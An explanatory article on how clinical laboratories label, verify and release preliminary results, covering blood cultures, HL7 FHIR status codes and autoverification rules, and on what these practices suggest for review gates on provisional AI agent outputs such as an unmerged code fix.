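# Staging gates for provisional AI outputs, and what clinical laboratories show about designing them

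## What are preliminary results and provisional AI outputs?

Clinical laboratories test blood, tissue and other specimens and report the results to the people treating the patient. Many tests run in stages over several days, and laboratories often release a *preliminary result* for use before they have finished all testing on the specimen. A *final result* is one that an authorised person or an approved rule has verified as complete. *Verification* is the check that permits a result to leave the laboratory, and *discordance* is disagreement between a preliminary result and the final one.

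AI systems raise a related problem because they can write a report or a computer program in minutes, and people can act on it before anyone has read it carefully. Laboratories have decades of experience with results that doctors use before they are final, so their rules are an obvious place to look for guidance. How far those rules apply to AI depends on what is unfinished in a preliminary result and in an AI output.

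### One blood culture, from the ward to the final report

A blood culture is a test for bacteria or fungi in the bloodstream. Doctors order it when they suspect a serious infection, especially sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Under the UK Health Security Agency's standard for laboratories, *Sepsis and systemic or disseminated infections* (2025), staff should preferably draw at least 40 millilitres of blood from an adult, spread over four bottles of broth, and put the bottles in an incubator within four hours.

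Treatment usually starts before the laboratory has any results. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, recommends taking cultures first where possible and then giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour, to patients with shock or probable sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, it allows up to three hours for a quick investigation. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low. Until results arrive, the doctor picks drugs that cover the most likely organisms, a practice known as empirical treatment.

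From this point, two computer systems hold different information about the same patient. The *laboratory information system* is the software that laboratory staff use to track specimens and record results. The *electronic health record* is the digital version of the patient's chart, which doctors and nurses read. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) followed results from the testing instrument through the first system into the second. They point out that clinicians making treatment decisions have no access to the laboratory's system. Clinicians see only what the laboratory sends, and some of that can be lost on the way. When the team sent the results of nine tests on a simulated patient between two US hospitals, the laboratory tab of the receiving record consistently lacked the specimen source.

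The incubator monitors the bottles for signs of growth. According to *Rapid Microbiological Diagnostics for Sepsis* (Harrison, Sohani and colleagues, 2026), half of the bottles that turn positive do so within about 12 hours, and a heavy infection can trigger the signal in five or six. The table, with times measured from that signal, compares the conventional timings in that review with those of one Scottish health board, NHS Dumfries and Galloway, which *Management of positive blood culture results in adults and children* (van Aartsen, 2025) sets out for the board's clinical staff.

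| Stage | Dumfries and Galloway (van Aartsen) | Conventional workflow (Harrison and colleagues) | What reaches the ward in Dumfries and Galloway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram stain | 1–2 hours, when the laboratory is staffed | Within 1 hour | A phone call |
| Identity of the organism | 8–24 hours | 24–48 hours | An electronic result with a provisional mark; no call |
| Provisional drug susceptibility | 24–48 hours | – | An electronic result with a provisional mark; no call |
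| Final report | Usually within 48 hours | About 48–72 hours, with final susceptibility | A report with a consultant's treatment options |

For the Gram stain, a scientist smears a drop of broth on a slide and applies dyes that turn one large group of bacteria purple and another pink. The result is something like "Gram-positive cocci", meaning round bacteria of the purple group. This narrows the possibilities but doesn't identify the species. *Staphylococcus aureus*, a dangerous pathogen, fits the description, and so do the skin bacteria that often get into a bottle from the needle site.

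The scientist who phones the ward in Dumfries and Galloway has no training in managing patients, and van Aartsen tells staff so. The scientist, who has not seen the patient, is reporting on a slide that the person on the ward has not seen. Sometimes the result passes through another person. *Impact of phenotypic rapid diagnostic assay on duration of empiric antibiotics* records that at Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital in the United States, the laboratory called the nurse, who then told the physician. A call can also go to the wrong person. *Antibiotic Management Following Urine and Blood Culture Results*, an audit at University Hospital Hairmyres in the UK, includes a case of drug-resistant *S. aureus* in which the laboratory phoned a consultant who no longer covered the ward. The patient started vancomycin, an antibiotic for such infections, a day later. The interim result did not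 formally appear until 16 days after the sample was taken.

Staffing matters as much as technique at this step. *Timeliness and accuracy of reporting preliminary blood culture results* (Schifman, Meier and Souers, 2015) reports a median of 45 minutes between the growth signal and notification across 64 laboratories. Laboratories that processed bottles continuously took 37 minutes, while those that worked in intermittent batches took 124. In Dumfries and Galloway, a bottle that signals in the evening waits until the next morning.

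Meanwhile the staff spread some of the broth on plates to grow colonies, from which they identify the organism, often with a mass spectrometer that compares its proteins with a library. Then they expose it to a range of antibiotics to see which ones stop it. From the second stage onwards, nobody phones the results through, and van Aartsen expects the clinical team to look them up in the record. The laboratory does not routinely run susceptibility tests on likely contaminants, but van Aartsen warns that a missing susceptibility result is no evidence that the organism is harmless.

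The laboratory issues the final report after a consultant microbiologist has reviewed the results. By then the patient may have been on antibiotics for three days, possibly on a second or third choice of drug. Anyone who changed treatment based on provisional susceptibility results must check that decision against the final report.

### Why release anything early?

The case for early release begins with doctors having to choose the first drugs for sepsis before they know which organism is causing it. Harrison and colleagues put the death rate in sepsis at 20 to 30 percent, and those drugs help only if they work against the organism present, which resistant bacteria make less certain. UKHSA argues that a positive culture gives the doctor a second chance to get the treatment right, and releasing the result sooner brings that chance forward.

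It is not well established that faster results save lives. UKHSA concedes that robust data on patient outcomes are limited. Harrison and colleagues describe a large randomised trial in which mass spectrometry directly on positive bottles cut the time to identification from 56.5 to 38.5 hours but had no demonstrated effect on mortality. The reported benefits of rapid tests also depend heavily on antimicrobial stewardship programmes, in which specialists help colleagues interpret results and choose drugs, so early results seem to help most when someone is available to interpret them.

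Releasing a preliminary result early can also do harm. *Why do we call in the Blues (and Purples)?* (Fischer, Lorenzo and Schimmel, 2025) reviewed 94 patients at one US centre whose Gram stain had shown Gram-positive cocci, and classed 54 as having a true pathogen and 40 as having a likely contaminant. Of the 54, 36 had received vancomycin before the laboratory called, so the call did not start treatment for most of the truly infected patients. Of the 40 with a likely contaminant, 11 received vancomycin after the call. A genetic test that helps distinguish the two groups came back about 90 minutes after the Gram stain, and the team suggests phoning that result instead. The study was small and did not measure how a 90-minute delay would affect infected patients who were not yet on the right drug. Still, it shows that the earliest time a laboratory can release a result is not necessarily the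 best time.

*Deferral* means declining to give a preliminary answer and waiting for the final one. UKHSA's standard allows something close to this. Laboratories should normally report positive microscopy within two hours, but in some settings it may be safer to hold a result that arrives when few ward staff or microbiologists are available. The standard leaves that decision to each hospital.

Surgeons have much less time to wait. A *frozen section* is a rapid tissue diagnosis that a pathologist gives during an operation, perhaps to tell the surgeon whether a lump is malignant or whether tumour remains at the edge of the cut. Laboratory staff freeze the tissue, slice it thinly and stain it, and the pathologist reads the slide while the patient lies on the table. One department, described in *Rapid Automated Immunohistochemistry on Frozen Sections*, aims to give clinicians the answer around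 20 minutes after the tissue arrives. Working this fast lowers quality. According to *Shining a light on brain tumors*, freezing leaves ice crystals that obscure detail in the cells, the sample may miss the most informative part of a mixed tumour, and the method cannot supply the molecular profile on which later treatment depends. The final diagnosis comes from slower, better slides, days after the surgeon has acted. Unlike an antibiotic prescription, which a doctor can change the next morning, the removal of tissue cannot be undone. A pathologist who is unsure may therefore defer the diagnosis, and the surgeon then has to decide how to proceed without it.

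The sepsis guidelines also treat decisions differently depending on how much harm a mistake could do. Doctors start broad treatment on suspicion alone, but the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends narrowing it once the organism and its susceptibility profile are *confirmed*. Withdrawing the one drug that was working can do far more harm than giving an unnecessary drug for two days.

### Incomplete, unchecked, likely to change

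The word "preliminary" can refer to three properties that don't always occur together. A result is *incomplete* if tests on the specimen are still running. It is *unchecked* if nobody with the authority to approve it has done so. It is *likely to change* if later work has a good chance of contradicting it, rather than just adding to it.

A Gram stain result is incomplete by design, but a trained person has read the slide before the laboratory calls with the result. When the laboratory identifies the organism the next day, the name normally makes the earlier result more specific ("Gram-positive cocci" becomes "*Staphylococcus aureus*") without contradicting it.

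Laboratories also issue a preliminary result for bottles that have not tested positive. For adults, they report "no growth" at 48 hours but keep the bottles in the incubator until day five. UKHSA expects software to generate this interim report automatically, so no one has to review each one. The result is incomplete, but half of all positive bottles are detected within about 12 hours, so a bottle that is still negative after two days will probably stay negative.

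In overnight radiology, by contrast, a report is provisional only because a senior radiologist has not reviewed it yet. In many hospitals, a resident (a doctor still training as a radiologist) reads emergency scans at night, and colleagues treat patients based on that reading. The resident has looked at the whole scan, and no further test is pending. In the service that *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* evaluates, a consultant reviews the report the next day.

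How likely a result is to change depends more on the method and the case than on the label. Some laboratories now test drug susceptibility directly on fluid from the positive bottle, which can give a preliminary answer in as little as four hours. Harrison and colleagues note that the amount of bacteria in that fluid is not standardised, that specialists consider the method less reliable than the usual one, and that it suits only certain species growing alone. A four-hour result therefore deserves more trust in some patients than in others. Laboratories sometimes amend final reports too. How often each kind of result turns out to be wrong has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the label.

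To use an early result safely, a reader needs to know whether it is incomplete, unchecked or likely to change. If it is incomplete, the reader should watch for further information. If it is unchecked, somebody still has to check it. If it is likely to change, the reader should hold off on anything that would be hard to undo. Laboratories use status codes in their electronic reports to mark results as preliminary or final, but a single word cannot convey all these distinctions.

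### An agent's draft

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that can edit files, run programs, send messages or otherwise change things outside it. A *provisional output* is anything an AI system produces that has not yet passed the check required for its use. For example, a rough chart may need no check if an analyst glances at it and throws it away, but the same chart needs one if it goes into a company's accounts.

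A developer might ask an agent to repair a billing program that charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code, edits a function, runs the project's automated tests and submits the edit as a proposed change, with a paragraph explaining the fault and the fix. The proposal stays separate from the shared code until someone merges it into the version everyone uses. The company requires a second developer to read every change before the merge. Until the second developer has read the agent's edit, it is a provisional output, even if it passes all the tests. Passing them is evidence about the edit, but it is not the check the company requires, and the tests may not cover the customers who were charged twice.

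A laboratory's preliminary result, such as a Gram stain, has usually been checked but is incomplete, whereas an agent's draft often looks complete but is unchecked. There are exceptions, since automatic no-growth reports go out without anyone checking them individually, and some agents plainly mark the gaps in the work they hand over. Any doctor who reads "Gram-positive cocci" can see that the organism hasn't been named yet and that more is to come. The billing fix, however, has a title, an explanation and a row of passed tests, and it would look much the same if it were wrong.

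Another difference is that a preliminary culture result becomes more reliable with time, because the organism keeps growing on the plate and the laboratory keeps testing it. If the early answer was wrong, the final one will often reveal the error without anyone looking for it. An agent's proposed change has no final result coming, so it won't become more reliable unless somebody reads it. The closest medical equivalent to the agent's draft is a resident's overnight scan report, but a consultant is already scheduled to review that report the next day.

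Since waiting does not help, something has to make the check happen. A *staging gate* is a point where a system holds an output until someone meets a stated condition, such as a recorded review. In the billing example, the gate is a setting in the company's code-hosting software that blocks the merge until a second developer has approved the change. The *commit* comes after the gate and is the step at which an agent's staged output takes effect outside the system. (Programmers also use "commit" for saving a change to a project's history, a different and much smaller step.) If the company's servers automatically deploy merged code, the merge is the commit, and the new function then starts handling real customers' money.

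An *escape* is a faulty or unreviewed output that people release or use despite the checks meant to stop it. An output can escape through the gate, as when the second developer reads the billing fix, misses the mistake and approves it. It can also go around the gate, as when a colleague in a hurry copies the agent's unmerged function into a live system. That is an escape even if the code turns out to be perfect, because nobody knew it was when they used it. A phoned Gram stain result also reaches the ward long before the final report, but it is not an escape, because the laboratory's rules allow its release at that stage and the doctor has been told what is still missing.

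## How do laboratories show whether a result is preliminary, final or corrected?

Electronic laboratory reports carry status codes that show how far the testing has got. HL7, an international standards body for health data, defines these codes in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that lets one organisation's software read another's records. Every laboratory report in FHIR must have exactly one status.

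### The codes and the moves between them

The table paraphrases HL7's definitions. The last column gives the moves that follow from them.

| Status | Meaning | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| registered | The report exists in the system but has no content yet | partial, preliminary, final |
| partial | Some data are available, but they may be incomplete or unverified | preliminary, modified, final |
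| preliminary | Verified early results are available, but not all results are final | modified, final |
| modified | The laboratory has changed an issued report that was not yet final | modified again, final |
| final | The report is complete and an authorised person has verified it | amended, corrected, appended, entered-in-error |
| amended | The laboratory has changed the report in some way since it was final | any further amendment, entered-in-error |
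| corrected | The laboratory has changed a final report to repair an error | any further amendment, entered-in-error |
| appended | The laboratory has added to a final report and left the existing content alone | any further amendment, entered-in-error |
| entered-in-error | The laboratory has withdrawn a report that should never have existed | none |

There are two more codes. "Cancelled" covers a test that the laboratory never started or never completed, for instance because the tube broke, and "unknown" means that the sending system can't determine which status applies.

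A blood culture report might pass through several statuses. It is registered when the order reaches the laboratory and becomes preliminary when a scientist reports the Gram stain. If a colleague rechecks the slide and sees that the bacteria are pink rather than purple, the report becomes modified. It becomes final once the species and drug susceptibilities are complete. If the doctor then asks about one more antibiotic, the laboratory adds that result and the report becomes appended. If the laboratory finds that it named the wrong species, it issues a corrected report, and if the whole report belongs to another patient, it marks the report entered-in-error.

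A report cannot go back from final to preliminary. The last four codes in the table all describe events after a final release, so the record still shows that people may have relied on the earlier version. HL7's older message format, Version 2, similarly allows a final result to be changed only with a corrected result.

The word "amended" can mean two things. In the general standard, it covers any change after the final report, and "corrected" and "appended" are two kinds of amendment. HL7's *Laboratory Report Workflow*, a draft guide for laboratories, uses it only for changes that affect neither the result nor its interpretation, such as changes to a patient's details. A doctor who sees "amended" therefore can't tell whether the change matters to treatment without knowing which usage the laboratory follows. The label "corrected" doesn't show what changed, but the accreditation rules of the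 College of American Pathologists (CAP), as quoted in Beaumont's *Notification of Corrected Laboratory Results*, require laboratories to identify both the original and the corrected data.

### "Partial" and "preliminary"

HL7's FHIR standard distinguishes "partial" from "preliminary" reports, though in ordinary English the two words could describe the same report. A partial report may contain unverified data, whereas the early results in a preliminary report have been verified. FHIR treats "preliminary" as a subtype of "partial", so every preliminary report is also partial, but a partial report isn't necessarily preliminary.

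The laboratory guide turns this into a test that software can apply, using the report's field for the person who vouches for it. If some results are not yet final and the field is filled in, the report is preliminary. If the field is empty, the report can only be partial. For example, a Gram stain result would be preliminary if a trained scientist had read and released it, but partial if a trainee had entered it and it was still awaiting approval.

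The guide distinguishes the codes somewhat differently when it describes their typical uses. It recommends "partial" when some results are ready and others will follow, perhaps because the first ones are urgent. It recommends "preliminary" for verified results that are known to change over time, such as those from cultures of the slow-growing bacteria that cause tuberculosis. By that account, "preliminary" means that a result is incomplete, checked and likely to change, while "partial" means only that something is missing or unverified.

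Each result within a report also has its own status. HL7 defines a "preliminary" result as an initial or interim observation whose data may be incomplete or unverified, whereas "preliminary" on a report means that the results have been checked. If a developer displays a single result's status as the status of the whole report, a doctor could think that someone has checked the result when nobody has.

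### Why software may not ignore the status

FHIR marks a result's status as a *modifier* element, which HL7's *conformance rules* define as one that software cannot safely ignore, because its value may change what the rest of the record means. The rules compare status with the patient's name. A result is nearly useless without the name, because there is no way to tell whom it is about, but leaving the name out doesn't make the result false. If software ignores the status "entered-in-error", however, it will treat a measurement that was never made as real.

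Any program that extracts data from a record for display, conversion or decision support must therefore account for how the status affects that data. Programs that only pass whole records along unchanged are exempt.

This rule doesn't guarantee that readers will see a report's status on their screens. HL7 says it made the status a modifier because of the code for withdrawn reports, not because of the difference between preliminary and final ones. Developers can comply by having their software reject any status value it doesn't support, and the rules give the example of an application that accepts only final results. If software generates a text summary of the record, the summary must include the status, but Health Intersections' *#FHIR Implementers Safety Checklist* (2016) points out that receiving systems need not display that text. They can build their own view from the data.

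Compliance also depends on developers carrying out tedious checks. Health Intersections calls most of the checks on its list chores that are easily ignored, and takes the lack of feedback on the official checklist as a sign that not many people read it. One failure it describes is a report that enters the health record under the wrong patient's name and then has to be retracted. It says mishandling such retractions is a well-known cause of clinical safety failures.

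HL7 is drafting a way to label health data that AI has produced or influenced. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* proposes a tag meaning "Artificial Intelligence Asserted", placed among a record's security labels. HL7's draft specification does not make that field a modifier, which is a field that software must take account of when it reads a record. Software that reads a laboratory report must therefore take account of a withdrawn status, but the modifier rule does not require it to take account of the AI tag. The tag also does not show whether a person has checked the content.

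### How a label gets lost

A status code can be lost at several points between the laboratory system and the doctor's screen, starting with translation. Many laboratory systems still send results in HL7's Version 2 format, so software has to convert their codes, and HL7 (2025) publishes a map for doing so. Most codes have an obvious equivalent. For example, "Results stored; not yet verified" becomes "partial". But the map gives no equivalent for two of the codes for unfinished reports, "Some, but not all, results available" and "Corrected, not final".

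The second gap matters for the misread Gram stain. The map converts to Release 4 of FHIR, and the code list in HL7's *DiagnosticReportStatus* for that release has no "modified". The laboratory can send a message that an early result was wrong, but whoever builds the connection has to decide how to convert it. If they choose "preliminary", which seems the natural substitute, the doctor sees a new early result with no sign that it contradicts the last one. Later releases of FHIR include "modified", but that helps only if both systems use them. HL7's draft map for individual results has a similar gap, with no target code for "Entered - Not Verified".

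When a laboratory sends a report as a FHIR document, the document has its own status, which can differ from the report's. Release 4 of FHIR allows only four values for the document's status, so the laboratory guide recommends converting "corrected" and "appended" to "amended", and "cancelled" to "final". A program that reads only the document's status would mistake a test the laboratory never completed for a finished one.

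A receiving system may not support every status code a laboratory sends. OpenMRS's *DiagnosticReport Resource*, the documentation of an open-source medical record system, lists support for five report statuses: preliminary, final, amended, cancelled and unknown. That leaves no exact match for a corrected report, or for one that the laboratory has withdrawn. Oracle's interface can return reports of various statuses, and its *diagnostic report* documentation suggests that app developers filter by status if they want only final or corrected results, or want to exclude those entered in error. Without that filter, an app may show withdrawn reports beside valid ones.

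*Validating Laboratory Results in Electronic Health Records* (Perrotta and Karcher, 2016), a CAP study, comes closest to measuring how often such things happen in hospitals. Staff at 45 institutions opened the health record to see results as clinicians see them, and checked results from 16 kinds of test, including blood cultures and tissue reports. They assessed whether each result matched the laboratory's own, included all the required elements and had a usable layout.

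| Question | Share of results that passed |
|---|---|
| Was the result accurate? | 99.3% (1,052 of 1,059) |
| Did it contain every essential element? | 69.6% (732 of 1,051) |
| Was the format appropriate? | 90.9% |

The numbers and words in the results nearly always arrived intact, but the details around them often did not. Ford (2015), reporting on the same study, says that the items most often missing were the laboratory's name and address and the date and time of the result or report. When a patient has several versions of one report, the reader may need the date to tell which came last. The most common formatting fault was extraneous information on the screen.

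The study could not measure how often the word "preliminary" is lost, because it excluded preliminary and unverified results. Status labels are plausibly at least as likely to be lost as dates and addresses, but that is an inference. Losing "preliminary" could also do more harm than losing an address, because a result without that label looks final.

Laboratories can catch these faults by checking the clinicians' screens, but many do not do so regularly. According to Ford, 79.5 percent of laboratory directors reviewed how results appeared when their institution introduced its health record. Only 61.4 percent repeated the review at least every two years, as CAP's checklist requires, and 6.8 percent never reviewed the display. Documented complaints about format were rare, with 77 percent of laboratories receiving less than one a month, but this is weak reassurance because a doctor who never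 sees a label has no reason to complain that it is missing.

Incident reports give some idea of the consequences. Liberatore (2018), in *Beyond the Lab*, analysed 775 laboratory-test events that Pennsylvania health facilities reported over two years and linked to information technology. The reports contained 917 problems, of which 181 were errors of output or display, 59 of them in the steps after the laboratory's analysis. In one case, a patient's blood cultures were positive but the health record did not flag the result in red. Liberatore also cites two cases from another publication in which the laboratory system had cancelled duplicate orders but the health record still showed them as pending, so the ward would have been waiting for results that would never arrive. Only three of the 775 events harmed a patient. However, staff chose what to report and no category counted lost status labels,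 so these figures cannot show how often labels are lost or how often that harms patients.

Some displays have no room for the label. In a 2013 interview published by ADLM, a US association for laboratory medicine, an expert examined a summary of results in a health record. The summary had no space for comments, such as a warning that the specimen was damaged, and did not show whether other tests were pending. The expert added that formal requirements covered the official laboratory report but not unofficial displays like this one. Displays can also omit the method used to produce a result. Neither health record at the two hospitals that Luu and colleagues studied showed the method, although it is often the best clue to how likely an early result is to change.

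### Do readers heed a warning?

A hospital laboratory in Newfoundland, Canada, attached a written caution to one kind of early result, going further than a status code. Daley, Comerford and colleagues (2016) examined what physicians did when they received it, in *The Performance of Direct Disk Diffusion for Community Acquired Bacteremia*.

The result came from direct susceptibility testing, which uses fluid straight from the positive bottle. Staff put a few drops on a plate with antibiotic discs and checked the next day which drugs had stopped the bacteria from growing. This gave a result about 24 hours after the bottle signalled positive, compared with 48 hours for the standard test. The laboratory added a comment that the direct result might not correlate with the standard one.

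The caution was justified. For gentamicin, the two methods agreed in 96.6 percent of the 89 cultures. For the common combination of amoxicillin and clavulanic acid, they agreed in only 52.8 percent, and in 20.2 percent the quick test reported a resistant organism as susceptible. This error is the most dangerous kind because a doctor who trusts the result may switch the patient to a drug that doesn't work.

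An infectious disease physician then reviewed the records and judged each treatment decision made between the quick result and the standard one. In 47 cases (52.8 percent), the treating physician left the patient on broad antibiotics when the quick result supported a narrower drug. The treating physician narrowed the treatment in 18 cases and replaced an unsuitable drug with a suitable one in five. In eight cases, the original choice was already right. The other 11 included six in which the treating physician broadened the treatment unnecessarily and one in which the physician switched the patient from a suitable drug to an unsuitable one.

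Daley and colleagues judge the 47 unchanged cases inconsistently. Their results table lists them as inappropriate, because the reviewer assumed that the quick result was accurate and that the physician had received it. In their discussion, they call the same inaction appropriate and attribute it to the warning, which had made physicians unsure of the result. Both judgments make some sense, because ignoring the quick result kept a patient on needlessly broad drugs for another day if it was correct, but may have avoided a serious mistake if it was wrong.

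The study does not establish that the warning caused the inaction, though, because it had no comparison group that received the same results without the comment, and it did not ask the physicians why they acted as they did. A randomised trial of 251 patients, which Daley and colleagues cite, suggests a different explanation. A rapid molecular test agreed with the standard method in 94 percent of patients and gave results 15 hours sooner, but physicians changed treatment because of it in only 16 of 129 cases. Many doctors may prefer not to change treatment for a patient who seems to be improving, whatever the laboratory sends. In Newfoundland, physicians changed or stopped treatment in 32 of the 89 cases despite the warning.

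Daley and colleagues conclude from this that laboratories should stop direct susceptibility testing altogether. They argue that a rapid result cannot help a patient if it is wrong, and that a warning may make physicians trust the result's quality less. The argument is strong for drugs such as amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, for which the rapid test was right little more than half the time. Even with a warning, the physician can't tell which results are correct, and must either risk acting on a wrong one or wait for the standard result, which would have come anyway.

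The argument is weaker for the whole test. The laboratory put the same general caution on results that were nearly always right and results that were often wrong. It could have released results only for the drugs on which the two methods agreed well, but even that would need more data than this study has. The quick test made no serious errors for gentamicin, but only about five of the 89 organisms were resistant to the drug, so the test had few chances to miss resistance.

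A comment can help the reader interpret a result as well as express doubt about it. In *Words Matter*, Harding, Harris and Brummett (2026) tested interpretive comments at Wesley Medical Center in Kansas. They sent clinicians a survey with six patient cases in 2019, changed how the laboratory reported several common organisms, and sent the same cases with the new wording in 2024. Respondents chose what to do based on each result.

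| Result in the case | Guidance in the report | Correct in 2019 | Correct in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a positive blood culture | Added between surveys | 58% | 92% |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* culture | Added between surveys | 86% | 98% |
| *Clostridioides difficile* tests | Detailed in both surveys | 92% | 98% |
| Pneumococcal urine test | Detailed in both surveys | 95% | 94% |
| Group C *Streptococcus* culture | None in either survey | 72% | 81% |

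In the blood culture case, respondents had to decide whether to narrow a patient's antibiotics, the kind of change most of the Newfoundland physicians had not made. Correct answers rose by 34 percentage points after the laboratory added guidance. They also rose by nine points in the streptococcus case, where the wording had not changed, so some of the improvement may come from five years of training or a different set of respondents. The remaining difference is still large, but these were survey answers about hypothetical patients, and respondents had the report in front of them. On a ward, the doctor first has to open the result and notice the comment.

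Harding and colleagues were also explaining results that the laboratory had reason to trust. Clear wording can help a doctor understand what a reliable result means for treatment, but it can't make a result more reliable. If a result is often wrong and nobody can tell when, the laboratory has to improve the test or withhold the result.

A label alone also leaves the recipient to decide what to do with the result. A hospital that wants to ensure no program acts on an unfinished result can use the option in HL7's rules to have the receiving software refuse anything that is not final. The status code then works as a staging gate, but it would also block a correct preliminary Gram stain result that a scientist had already checked and a doctor was waiting for.

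## What must happen before a laboratory releases a result?

A status such as "preliminary" or "final" is only as reliable as the check behind it. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, sets the main requirements for that check. The current edition (ISO, 2022), which replaced the 2012 edition, requires authorised staff to review results and authorise them before release. This applies to preliminary results too. The laboratory must identify them as preliminary in the report and must always send the final report afterwards.

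### Verification by a person

Staff check the equipment before they consider any patient's result. In *internal quality control*, they regularly run samples of known content through the analyser to check that it measures them correctly. If it doesn't, ISO requires the laboratory to hold back patients' results. When the failure suggests errors large enough to matter clinically, staff must reject the results, fix the fault and retest the patients' samples. They must also review all results since the last successful control, some of which may already have reached a ward.

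Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues (2019), in *Post-analytical laboratory work*, recommend that Croatian laboratories review and confirm each patient's result as two independent activities. The reviewer compares the result with the patient's diagnosis and earlier results, and with the *reference interval*, which usually covers the middle 95 percent of a reference population. A suspicious result may call for a repeat test or a fresh sample. If doubt remains, the laboratory releases the report without that result, so the doctor can use the others without waiting. The laboratory also adds a comment explaining what is missing and what to do next.

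Emergency laboratories often release each result as soon as it is ready. *Management of postanalytical processes in the clinical laboratory* (López Yeste, Izquierdo Álvarez and colleagues, 2021), Spanish guidance written for the 2012 edition of the standard, points out that someone must then also check that each new result is consistent with those the laboratory has already sent.

### Verification by computer rules

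Staff can't give every result this much attention. The biochemistry laboratory at Çanakkale Onsekiz Mart University Hospital in Turkey runs about 270,000 tests a month. It uses *autoverification*, in which software releases the results that satisfy a set of rules and people see only the rest. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) sets out the rules for every test. The software applies them all at once and sends a result that breaks any of them to a specialist, noting which rule it broke.

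Suppose a patient's potassium was 4.2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) on Monday. On Wednesday the analyser measures 7.4 mmol/L, along with a very low calcium of 6 mg/dL in the same tube. The table applies Çinpolat's rules to this invented result.

| Rule | What holds back a potassium result | The 7.4 result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | A failed control on the analyser | Pass |
| Instrument flags | A warning of a clot, carry-over from another sample or a mechanical fault | Pass |
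| Serum indices | Interference, such as potassium leaking from burst red cells (haemolysis) | Pass |
| Measuring range | A value outside the range that the analyser measures reliably | Pass |
| Range limit | A value outside the reference interval, roughly 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L | Hold |
| Critical value | A value that needs urgent medical attention | Hold |
| Delta check | A change of more than 14.4% from a result in the past 90 days | Hold |
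| Consistency | A value above 7 mmol/L with low calcium, magnesium or alkaline phosphatase | Hold |

The *delta check* compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Here the change is (7.4 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2, or 76 percent. The laboratory derived its limit of 14.4 percent from a formula for the *reference change value*, the largest difference that ordinary variation would usually produce:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

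CV_A is the imprecision of the analyser and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both in percent. The formula includes √2 because both measurements vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that about 95 percent of ordinary differences fall inside it. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, put the natural variation of potassium at 3.9 percent, which would give a limit of 10.8 percent if the analyser were perfect and a wider one once its imprecision is included. The software will still hold about one in twenty results from patients in whom nothing has changed.

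The consistency rule points to a possible explanation for the potassium result of 7.4. Tubes for blood counts often contain a potassium salt of EDTA, a chemical that stops clotting by binding calcium. If a little of it gets into the chemistry tube, the potassium reading rises and the calcium reading falls. The analyser has measured the sample correctly, but the sample no longer represents the patient's blood. Another rule is designed to detect tubes that have stood too long, in which the cells use up glucose and leak potassium. It holds results that combine a potassium above 6 mmol/L with very low glucose and little haemolysis.

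A specialist now has to find out what happened. For a failed delta check, Lenicek Krleza and colleagues recommend reading the clinical data, contacting the doctor if necessary, retesting both the new sample and the old one, and inspecting the tubes for clots, haemolysis and wrong labels. If none of this explains the difference, staff should check the analyser again. Çinpolat's software also sends any repeat of a held test to a person, even if the new value passes the checks.

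A potassium of 7.4 can be an emergency, which makes it harder to decide whether to check the result before reporting it. At Çanakkale, staff notify the clinician of a critical value first and verify it afterwards. López Yeste and colleagues recommend checking the controls, the earlier results and the sample's identity and quality before anyone calls. Calling first could lead a doctor to treat a patient for a false result from a contaminated tube, but checking first delays the warning when the result is real, and that much potassium can stop the heart. ISO requires notification "as soon as relevant", which leaves the order to each laboratory.

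If a nurse labelled another patient's tube with this patient's name, any potassium between about 3.6 and 4.8 mmol/L would still pass both the range limit and the delta check. Most people's potassium falls in a narrow band, so one person's value looks much like another's. Rimac and colleagues express this as an *index of individuality*, the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. They consider tests with an index below 0.6 better at revealing swapped samples. Potassium has an index of 0.74 and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has an index of 0.27, so a swap is more likely to show up in the creatinine result if the doctor ordered that test.

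### How many results pass, and how laboratories test the rules

In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software released 71.1 percent of results without human review, but it cleared every result in only 21 percent of tubes. The gap is mostly because a tube clears completely only if all its tests pass. If each test had an independent 71 percent chance of passing, a tube with five tests would clear completely only 18 percent of the time. Real results are not independent, but the more tests a doctor orders, the more likely it is that at least one will need human review.

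The rates also varied by test, from 97.7 percent for LDL cholesterol to 23.5 percent for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure that doctors tend to order for patients who are already ill. A patient in intensive care may have the same abnormal result every day, and the range limit will hold it each time, even though the delta check shows no change. Çinpolat suggests writing rules that release such stable abnormal results. The time saved so far is modest. The median time from accepting a sample to verifying the result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

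ISO requires a laboratory to validate and approve its rules for automatic release before relying on them. Staff must review the rules regularly and check them again after system changes that could affect how they work. Staff must also be able to identify the results the software held and, as appropriate, find out who reviewed each one and when. The laboratory must be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

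Rimac and colleagues divide the initial testing into two phases. In the first, staff feed the software invented cases with known answers, including values just above, just below and exactly at every limit, absurd values, missing results and cases that break several rules at once. This shows whether the software does what its designers intended. In the second, specialists judge real results by hand and compare their decisions with the software's. The most important disagreements are those where the software would have released a result and the specialist would not, because each may call for a new rule. Throughout the testing, staff must make sure the software doesn't release anything to patients' records by itself.

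The second phase can reveal faults that the first cannot. Çinpolat's laboratory ran its validation for about six months, covering some 1.3 million results, with the software's decision shown in a column beside each one. The original range limits for potassium and other electrolytes were wider than the reference interval, to allow for measurement error. Reviewers noticed that voltage fluctuations and changes in the water supply were shifting some results by amounts too small to trigger the delta check, so the software kept approving them. The software was following its rules, but the limits were too loose, so the laboratory tightened them to the reference interval.

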